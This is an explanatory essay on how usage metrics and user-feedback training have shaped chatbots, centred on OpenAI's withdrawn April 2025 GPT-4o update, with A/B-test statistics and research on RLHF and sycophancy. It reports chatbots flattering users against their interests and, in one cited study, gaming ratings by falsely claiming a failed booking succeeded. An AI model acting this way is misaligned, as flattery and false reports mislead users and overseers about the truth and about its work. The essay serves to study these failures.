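# How engagement and retention metrics have figured in chatbot model decisions: the public record

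## How usage numbers can influence a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. The companies behind them include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Meta (Meta AI) and xAI (Grok). Character.AI, Replika and Chai make companion chatbots, which people use mainly as a friend, partner or fictional character rather than as a tool. These companies all have reason to track how many people use their product and how many come back, as social networks and game companies have done for years. Chatbots raise a new difficulty because the company can retrain the way its product talks, and a model that flatters people may keep them using it longer than one that corrects them.

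The influence of usage numbers on chatbots drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Outsiders know about the role of usage numbers in this and similar decisions from sources of varying reliability: company postmortems (published accounts of what went wrong), press investigations, lawsuits and a few research papers.

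### What the numbers count

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product. The most familiar is daily active users, the number of distinct people who use the product on a given day. Someone who sends one message counts the same as someone who talks for six hours. Active-user counts also depend on how a company defines "use" and over what period. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines a weekly active user as a person who sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month, so opening the app without sending a message does not count.

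The return rate, or retention, is the share of users who come back within a set period. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, counted Meta AI users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after first using it. Next-day return is a quicker measure of the same thing. A company can gain daily users by recruiting new ones even as older users leave, and only the return rate would show that loss.

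Time spent means minutes in the app, or a stand-in such as messages sent. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) used mean conversation length on Chai's platform. A long conversation may be the purpose of a companion chatbot, but it is ambiguous for a tool, since a person who needs twelve messages to fix a spreadsheet spends more time than one who needs two.

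Preference feedback is a user's direct judgement of a particular answer, given by a thumbs up or down or by choosing between two answers. By contrast, when a user returns the next day, the usage data doesn't show which of the previous day's answers mattered.

User feedback and retention are somewhat correlated. Han and colleagues compared first-day feedback with later retention and found that a rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. For a user with a 40% chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 42%. The researchers controlled for factors such as how many prompts a person sent on the first day, but this is still a correlation. People who already like a product probably tap more hearts and also come back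 more.

### From training to release

To update a chatbot, engineers start with a base model already trained on a large body of text. They first use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate good example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. These scores are called reward signals, and companies usually combine several with different weights. The company then evaluates the finished candidates on fixed test sets and has staff try them. A candidate that passes may go into an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares the results, before the company decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes roughly this sequence for ChatGPT, and lists "usage patterns" and preference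 feedback among the things the company looks at in its A/B tests.

A usage number can enter this process by four routes.

#### As a reward signal in training

Training on users' return is the most direct route but technically the most awkward, because the reward has to attach to a single answer, while the return happens a day or a week later and has many causes. Han and colleagues list next-day return among the signals a company could train on, but warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. They trained on hearts instead, partly because these correlated with retention.

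The team's experiment shows that training a chatbot on a proxy measure can have unintended effects. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, a signal the team chose partly for its link to retention. The team trained a reward model to predict which answers would get one, then trained three otherwise identical chatbots with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on that prediction and fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. With real users, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the 0.3 version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation,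 so the training favoured closing conversations.

Irvine and colleagues at Chai trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' interactions. They used it to reject low-scoring draft answers before users saw them, rather than to retrain the chatbot, and reported that retention rose by more than 30%.

#### In candidate selection

A company can use usage numbers to choose which finished model to release, even if it used none of them in training. The Decoder, a technology news site summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that one GPT-4o candidate became the favourite in A/B tests because users returned more often.

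Developers can also select a model before any user has tried it. At Meta, Han and colleagues ran ten earlier model versions through a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and scored the answers with their heart-predicting model. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version had received from users. They proposed using the score, together with other checks, to block releases that would please users less.

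#### In the design of features, prompts and notifications

A company can change a chatbot product without changing the model. It can add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, telling it to end answers with a question. It can give the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations, or send a notification to someone who has been away for two days. Each of these changes can raise the return rate and costs far less than a new round of training, so a company can try many of them.

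#### As a company target

In the same summary, The Decoder reported that OpenAI aimed in October 2025 to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Public projections create a similar pressure. ChatGPT was nearing one billion weekly users in July 2026, seven months later than OpenAI had first projected, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Such targets affect models only indirectly, by influencing which projects get staff and what managers do when testers dislike a candidate model that users keep coming back to. This influence is the hardest to trace afterwards because it doesn't appear in any code or reward weight.

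Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about model training, reported in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that leading people who train model behaviour at AI laboratories were not thinking about user retention at all. This is decent evidence about what those people were trying to do, but much weaker evidence about how managers choose between the models the trainers hand over. Even if the trainers' denial is honest, usage numbers could still influence a chatbot through other routes, such as that choice.

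### Why choosing is also optimizing

The online essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that engagement pressure can shape a model even if no usage numbers entered its training. If a company tries each change on some users and keeps it only when retention holds steady or improves, it filters out changes that drive users away. The essayist compares this process to evolution and to reinforcement learning in which the only possible rewards are 0 and 1.

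A toy calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a team's candidate models differ by accident, and their true return rates are normally distributed around 40% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Releasing a candidate at random gives 40% on average, releasing the better of two gives about 40.6%, and releasing the best of ten gives about 41.5%. If each winner becomes the starting point for the next round, with the same scatter, five rounds of choosing the better of two add almost three percentage points. In this example, traits that happen to bring people back accumulate even though nobody has trained a model to keep people talking.

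The calculation assumes that the team measures return rates perfectly and that the winner's full advantage carries over to the next version. In practice, measurement is less accurate and less of the advantage carries over. The number of choices matters even more. Han and colleagues used selection during training, where the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest reward score. With around 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, that makes roughly a million choices. A company choosing between finished models makes perhaps a few dozen a year. The essayist concedes the point, estimating that an A/B test yields one bit of information per proposed update, and doubts that such testing has shaped model behaviour much so far.

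Selecting among candidate models is a weak optimizer compared with training. It can still matter a good deal when the candidates differ sharply, because one choice then changes how the chatbot speaks to millions of people. Developers also learn from the results, so a team that has seen warmer models win three tests in a row will probably propose a warmer one next.

### What an A/B test can and cannot show

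Take an invented test. Users in arm A get the current model and 40.0% of them return the next day. Users in arm B get a candidate and 41.2% return. Whether the gap of 1.2 points means anything depends on how many people were in the test. The usual check divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect in it:

$$z = \frac{p_B - p_A}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\right)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two return rates, $p$ is their average (0.406) and $n$ is the number of users in each arm. Researchers conventionally take a $z$ above 1.96 as a sign that chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

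With 1,000 users in each group, the gap is 12 people and $z$ is about 0.5. Two identical models would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. With 100,000 users in each group, the gap is 1,200 people and $z$ is about 5.5, and identical models would produce a gap at least that large about once in 20 million tests. The plausible range for the true difference is then roughly 0.8 to 1.6 points. With 10,000 in each group, the size that Irvine and colleagues used, $z$ would be 1.7 and the team still could not tell whether the difference was real. A service with a huge user base therefore has an advantage, because it can detect, and so select for, differences far too small for any tester to notice in conversation.

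The formula also assumes that observations are independent. The invented test meets this condition by counting each person once. Han and colleagues assigned users at random but counted prompts, a million in each arm. Prompts from the same person tend to resemble each other, so their margin of error is probably too narrow. The 28% gain in hearts is large enough to hold up with a wider margin, but the 9.7% gain, with a reported 3.4% probability of a gap that large by chance, is less certain.

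Even a $z$ of 5.5 doesn't show why people returned. The candidate may have given better answers, agreed with people more, or ended each answer with a tempting question. It may have guessed confidently where the old model would have said it didn't know, so fewer people tried a competitor. Some people may have come back because an earlier answer was wrong and they needed another. The return rate counts all of these visits equally. Heavier use also doesn't show that people are better off. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* links extended daily use to worse outcomes for users, but this is a correlation, and people who are already struggling may use the chatbot more. To separate the explanations, a company has to read conversations, test for sycophancy directly, or ask users how they are doing.

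### Three legal terms

Evidence of whether a company did any of this, and of how its managers interpreted the results, is mostly in internal documents, and lawsuits are one of the few ways to make those public. A plaintiff starts a civil case by filing a complaint, and its statements are allegations until someone proves or admits them. During discovery, before trial, each side must hand over documents and give testimony. A settlement ends the dispute without a trial, often for money. According to U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms*, settlements usually don't involve an admission of fault, so a case can end with its central claims neither proved nor refuted.

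## How OpenAI chose the April 2025 GPT-4o update

Outsiders can follow much of OpenAI's decision on the April 2025 update from published accounts. The company published two postmortems within eight days of the first rollout, and in November 2025 The New York Times published an investigation that drew on interviews with employees. Both the fuller postmortem and the investigation report that people who tried the new model in a test liked it, that some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts, and that the company released it anyway. They differ on what the test measured and on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

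### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It expected users to notice little. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* has three sentences, which mention better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes that made the model more proactive in guiding conversations.

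Users began complaining almost at once. When one asked about a joke business selling "shit on a stick", ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Saturday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for lavishing praise) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). On Sunday 27 April he wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

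OpenAI later wrote that it had monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the wording from before and after the change, and *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the two versions side by side. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

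Willison wrote in a correction that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" line in the old system prompt did not cause the problem, and that other observers said the line had been there for much longer. Fortune (2025) had earlier reported the line as a possible cause, and Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had written on X that the original system message had unintended effects. The new prompt was a stopgap while the company restored the old model.

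OpenAI began that rollback on Monday 28 April and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder reported that free users were switched back first and paying users on Tuesday. By then the update had been live for everyone for about four days.

### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on Tuesday 29 April. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It described a training error but left out the A/B tests, its testers' doubts and the decision to release the update. Joanne Jang, the head of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, gave much the same explanation in a Reddit question-and-answer session within hours of the rollback. According to VentureBeat,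 she acknowledged that giving too much weight to signals such as the thumbs up had been a mistake.

In a fuller postmortem on 2 May, OpenAI said that each update merges many small changes, which staff first test separately. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

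An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 1 point higher on the thumbs signal. With the primary signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If the company adds the thumbs signal at a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher overall, even though the primary signal hasn't changed. OpenAI didn't give the actual weights in either postmortem, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment.

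Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are preference feedback, so OpenAI's account of the training includes no engagement metric. OpenAI mentions usage numbers only when describing the next stage, its review of the finished model.

In that review, the fixed tests, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations, generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, and the company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their "usage patterns". These results were also positive.

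No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the process did not yet include their work. The only warning came from expert testers in the vibe check. Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change of tone and style.

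OpenAI said it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics based only on subjective impressions. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later admitted that this was the wrong call. Whatever else influenced the decision, OpenAI has confirmed that users' responses in a test outweighed its testers' judgement.

OpenAI had chosen models this way before. In August 2024, eight months before the sycophantic update, it announced another GPT-4o update in its release notes and said that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new model, according to experiment results and qualitative feedback. In the same entry, OpenAI said it would like to describe exactly how the answers differed but was still researching how to measure and communicate such changes.

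OpenAI did not disclose how many people took part in the April test, how long it ran or how far ahead the new model was on any metric, so "positive signals" could mean a large lead or a difference too small for any individual user to notice.

### What employees told The New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

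Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, is one source for the account of the usage numbers. He joined OpenAI in 2022 after working at Dropbox and Instacart. He told the reporters on the record that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it has since bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial at the time. OpenAI had until then judged its demonstrations by whether they impressed people, and some colleagues asked Turley why it would matter whether anyone used ChatGPT.

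By April 2025 he was overseeing the GPT-4o update. Engineers had built many versions with slightly different training recipes, and the company picked the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. It then tested these on users, and one version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Some claims about what happened next are better supported than others.

| Claim by Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Source they give | What OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 |
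|---|---|---|
| Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measuring stick | None named | Nothing on return rates; "usage patterns" are one of three kinds of A/B metric |
| Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily | Four employees | The users who tried the model seemed to like it |
| The Model Behavior team thought that HH felt off | One member of the team | Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off |
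| The team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy | Three employees | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
| Performance metrics won out over the vibe check | None named | OpenAI launched because of positive signals from users |
| OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March | None named | OpenAI went back to "the previous GPT‑4o version" |

### Return rates and "usage patterns"

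OpenAI has not said that people returned to the new model more often. The claim comes from the four employees, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite no document for it. Four people's accounts are still fairly good evidence for a simple test result, and the claim fits what the company has said publicly. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return rates were very likely among the "usage patterns" in the April test.

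How much return rates counted in the decision is much less certain. Users preferred HH's answers and also came back to it more often, so a manager who had never seen a return rate might well have picked the same model. A candidate that brought people back more often but whose answers they liked less would be a better test of the managers' priorities, but neither account describes one.

In its postmortem, OpenAI described a yes-or-no decision about a single candidate model, but according to the reporters' investigation, the company compared a handful of candidates on real users and chose the one that performed best. Picking the best of several models by a user metric selects for that metric more strongly than checking that one model doesn't lower it. It also selects for any trait that happens to raise the metric, including flattery.

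The accounts conflict most on what the testers knew. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, while three employees said that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true, because the team could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without anyone recording it as a formal test finding. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't date the channel, but they place it before the release in their narrative. If that order is right, "slightly off" understated the team's concern.

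Some retellings go beyond the original reporting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* presents the release as management's choice to prioritize engagement metrics over a warning from the Model Behavior team. It also says HH became the favourite because users returned more often, and omits that they preferred its answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that metrics won out over the team's impressions, which is close to OpenAI's own admission. They did not report that anyone set out to make the model flatter people to increase usage, and they described the harm to users as inadvertent.

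Neither account names the person who approved the launch. Turley was overseeing the update, but that doesn't establish that he made the final decision or made it alone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) listed the approval process among its open questions, along with the update's scores on OpenAI's internal tests and the score required for release. The Times investigation four months later left these questions open.

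### The version OpenAI went back to

Published accounts disagree about which model replaced HH. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names the November 2024 version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Hill and Valentino-DeVries name GG, from late March 2025.

OpenAI almost certainly went back to the March version, not the November one. On 29 April it wrote in its release notes that it had reverted "the most recent update", and the GPT-4o update before that one dates from 27 March. A return to November would also have undone the January and March updates. The mistake may come from how OpenAI names its models for outside developers. It offered them the March version under the general name chatgpt-4o-latest and said that a dated version would follow, so someone looking for the last GPT-4o model with a date in its name could easily have picked the November one.

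GG was also sycophantic. Altman had complained in a post about "the last couple of" updates, and GG was the one before HH. Two days later, OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". GG probably was more balanced than HH, but hundreds of millions of people went back to a model that Altman had just called annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who name no source for this, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. On their account, OpenAI again accepted a known problem with tone, but this time not because of usage numbers.

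### Turley on which numbers count

Turley has discussed ChatGPT's metrics in several interviews since the rollback. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, Heath asked him about users who had grown attached to the old model (*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*). Turley answered that OpenAI's goal "was not to keep you in the product" and that helping people with their goals often means they spend less time there. He said the company had no particular incentive to maximize time spent, because ChatGPT was free and earned its money from people who chose to subscribe.

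He also told Heath that "very near-term, metrics-driven decisions" usually ruin a product. He was explaining why OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for paying users even though usage was growing without it. The same criticism could equally be made of the April launch.

In March 2026 an interviewer for BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) asked Turley to divide 100 points among the numbers on his dashboard. He said he would put them all on long-term retention, because people who come back after three months must be getting real help with their problems. He also said there was no single thing to optimize for, and that he watches weekly active users too. He credited about a third of ChatGPT's growth to model improvements. These included small updates that respond to user feedback, and he said their effect shows up in retention.

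These statements are consistent if one distinguishes time spent from how often people return. Turley's assurances in August 2025 were about time spent, while the four employees claimed that people came back to HH more often. Turley has said openly that how often people return matters a great deal to him.

Three-month retention should be a safer guide than next-day return, since some people who enjoy flattery at first will tire of it within three months. But a team that wants to release an update this month cannot wait three months for a test result, so it has to rely on a quicker measure that it hopes will predict three-month retention. The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's April 2025 promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company did not explain how it would measure satisfaction, and if it uses retention, some people will still count as satisfied because the chatbot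 tells them what they want to hear.

### The promised launch rules

In the postmortem of 2 May, OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates. It undertook to:

- treat hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability and problems of personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
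- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests appear to exist, though the evidence comes from OpenAI. Rachitsky interviewed Turley for *Inside ChatGPT* the day before GPT-5 came out. According to a written summary of the interview, Lenny's Podcast's *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), Turley said that OpenAI now measures sycophancy with every model release and that GPT-5 had improved on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI was already working on a sycophancy test in April and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Georgetown Law noted that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone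 to verify them independently.

The promise to communicate is the easiest to check, and OpenAI has kept about half of it. Its release notes now cover changes that it might once have made without an announcement. In January 2026 it announced a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant. In March 2026 it announced that it was cutting back "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrasing invites another message, but OpenAI didn't explain how the phrasing had arisen or whether it had affected usage. Explanations of known limitations are harder to find. Two entries from June 2025, on voice mode and the o3-pro model, have a section for them, but none of the entries on tone and style from January to May 2026 does.

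OpenAI did not mention an alpha phase in the release notes, though it had promised one only for some launches. It did act on a related promise from its first postmortem, to let users choose among several default personalities. Turley told Heath in August 2025 that this choice had just become available. People who dislike flattery can choose another personality, but this does not address how OpenAI picks the default that most people will use.

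The rule on blocking launches matters most, because it would have stopped HH. It is also the hardest to verify from outside, since a model that testers stopped would normally not appear in release notes. The closest case in OpenAI's notes is from June 2025, when the company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which mark possibly problematic material. OpenAI acted quickly, but it was responding to a metric, and users already had the model. The promise of 2 May concerned cases where the metrics are good but a few experienced testers think something is wrong.

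## Did engagement metrics cause the sycophancy?

OpenAI and its critics broadly agreed that training on users' reactions had made GPT-4o flatter people, but they disagreed on whether the company had been trying to increase usage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement" and heading towards "increasingly misaligned models", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025). Lambert attributed the change to an error in training and evaluation, though he wrote that a surprising number of respected people in the field thought OpenAI had made it on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. He noted that long conversations cost OpenAI money, but he also thought the company had to protect ChatGPT's heavy use because that was its biggest advantage.

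Part of this dispute is about what "engagement" means. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* (Mowshowitz, 2025) criticizes both A/B tests and thumbs ratings. But thumbs ratings are preference feedback, not an engagement metric, so a company that trains on them can produce a flattering model without looking at usage data.

The sycophancy has four main possible causes: the new reward based on thumbs ratings, an older practice of training on users' choices between two answers, a selection process that favoured models people came back to, and changes to the system prompt, memory and tone. All four could have contributed, so the question is how much each did.

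### The new reward for thumbs ratings

OpenAI's explanation was that an extra reward for thumbs ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the primary reward signal. Accounts from inside the company fit this. Georgetown Law quotes an admission from Joanne Jang's Reddit session that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that several teams examined what went into HH, the April model, and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The reporters did not say whether "liked" meant a thumbs up, a choice between two answers, or both.

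Lambert inferred that the new signal probably came from a reward model that OpenAI had trained to predict, from one answer, whether the user would tap thumbs up or thumbs down. Standard reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same question. A single rating contains less information, because a thumbs up for a flattering answer doesn't show whether the person would have preferred a frank one. Lambert suspected that the chatbot had over-optimized against this reward model, meaning that it learned to write answers that scored well without being better. He added that reinforcement learning always optimizes the simplest of several rewards, though this is only a rule of thumb.

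Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, found it interesting that OpenAI had used thumbs data as an additional reward for the first time, and said it was risky to include thumbs-up data. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI did not promise in the postmortem to stop using such ratings as a reward.

It isn't certain that the April update was the first to use people's ratings in training. In its shorter explanation of 29 April, OpenAI said it generally uses "user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback" to teach its models. Three days later it wrote that the April update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on the same data. These statements can both be true if OpenAI had earlier used the ratings less directly, for example to pick training examples. The timing matters because people had complained of flattery before April.

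### The March version was already sycophantic

Kelsey Piper, another critic of the update, wrote about it in Vox's *When an AI tells you you're perfect* (2025). She says people had already found GPT-4o excessively flattering after the late-March update, and that things "really got out of hand" with the next one. The March update was GG, the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH, and Altman's complaint had covered GG too.

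There may have been earlier signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in March Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI did not release GG until 27 March, so some of these people had probably been talking to its predecessor. The emails are evidence that the conversations were unusually intense, but not necessarily that ChatGPT was flattering people.

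If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can only explain why HH was worse than GG, not why GG flattered people in the first place. That is compatible with OpenAI's statement that each of several changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales". It is less compatible with Semafor's summary, in which the problem seemed to stem from incorporating the thumbs buttons. But OpenAI also wrote that its primary reward signal "had been holding sycophancy in check", which is hard to reconcile with Altman's complaint, since his description implies that sycophancy was already a problem in March.

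If OpenAI had been using thumbs ratings for some time, they could help explain the sycophancy in both versions. But in that case, the new April reward doesn't fully explain it. Something older was making the model flatter people, and a report published in December 2025 describes a plausible cause.

### LUPO: training on head-to-head choices

In his "code red" memo, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) later explained in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, that the phrase covers signals such as one-click feedback from ordinary users, rather than evaluations by professionals. They wrote that an internal shift towards this feedback had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

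People involved in training told the reporters that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and asked which they preferred. They said OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal for GPT-4o. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

The method seems to have made the model more popular without making it much more capable. Pre-release versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. But daily active users rose, and one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump, as opposed to a small but statistically significant one. Some staff warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe, but GPT-4o's success with users led engineers to keep relying on the signals in later updates.

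Unlike the thumbs reward, LUPO could have shaped GG as well as HH, because OpenAI kept using it from one update to the next. But if OpenAI had used head-to-head choices for most of GPT-4o's life, they don't by themselves explain why complaints surged over one weekend in April 2025. OpenAI may have increased their weight, or their effect may have built up over several updates, but the published account gives neither dates nor weights. The simplest reading that fits both versions is that LUPO pushed GPT-4o towards flattery over a long period and the April changes pushed it much further. This is an inference that nobody at OpenAI has stated in the accounts published so far.

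Lambert quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company by then, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, "especially when the user does both". In LUPO, users did both. Someone who asks whether their business plan is any good has a stake in the answer, whereas a hired expert who reads the same exchange does not.

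The critics' strongest argument is probably that an engagement metric may have influenced training indirectly. The model learned from people's choices, but daily active users were one of the numbers OpenAI could use to see that the approach was succeeding. If engineers kept the method because that number rose, then the metric shaped the training of later models even though no usage figure was ever part of a reward.

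The evidence is thin. One unnamed person vouches for the size of the rise but gives no figure. A rise measured in an A/B test would be much more convincing than one on a dashboard, which also reflects other things that bring people to ChatGPT, such as the popular image generator that OpenAI added in late March 2025. "Success with users" could also mean that people preferred GPT-4o's answers. OpenAI's postmortems do not mention training on head-to-head choices. The more detailed one lists side-by-side preferences only among the results of A/B tests, though it names "do users like them" as one of the questions behind the company's reward signals.

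### What people reward when they judge answers

Anthropic researchers had linked people's preferences to sycophancy well before the update, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They took 15,000 pairs of replies from crowdworkers' conversations with a chatbot, in which the workers had picked the better reply in each pair. They used GPT-4 to label the replies for 23 features, such as whether they were truthful, empathetic or in line with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the workers' choices. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors, but the effect was small, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be picked.

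The team also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2, using answers about 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Truthful answers that also explained the mistake scored better, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher about 45% of the time. Training against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, and the chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic before this training. Human approval is therefore one source of sycophancy, but not the only one.

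A six-point advantage sounds too small to matter, but training can magnify it. Reward models usually turn choices into scores with the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If agreeable answers beat frank ones 56% of the time, their scores differ by about 0.24. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, which penalizes the model for straying too far from its starting point, the trained model ideally gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$. The number $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose half of the original answers were agreeable and the two kinds differ in nothing else that affects the score. At $\beta=5$ the agreeable share rises to 77%, and at $\beta=10$ to 92%. A mild preference among users has become a habit of the chatbot.

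Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mechanism in general (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They showed that the initial direction of change depends on whether agreement and reward go together across the answers the original model would give:

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[s]\right|_{\beta=0}=\operatorname{Cov}(s,r)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for an answer that endorses the user's belief and 0 for one that does not, and $\operatorname{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is positive when endorsing answers tend to score higher. This helps with the dispute about GPT-4o because covariances add up. If a company combines a primary reward with a user-feedback reward at weight $w$, then

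$$\operatorname{Cov}(s,r)=\operatorname{Cov}(s,r_{\text{primary}})+w\operatorname{Cov}(s,r_{\text{user}})$$

A negative first term acts as the kind of check on sycophancy that OpenAI described, but a large enough second term outweighs it. OpenAI could estimate how much thumbs ratings and head-to-head choices each contributed to HH's flattery by using its weights and training data, which outsiders don't have.

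In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots directly on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played the users, who wanted therapy-like conversation, help with a booking, advice about a decision or answers to political questions. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbots on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and the chatbots reliably learned to game the ratings, for example by claiming that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

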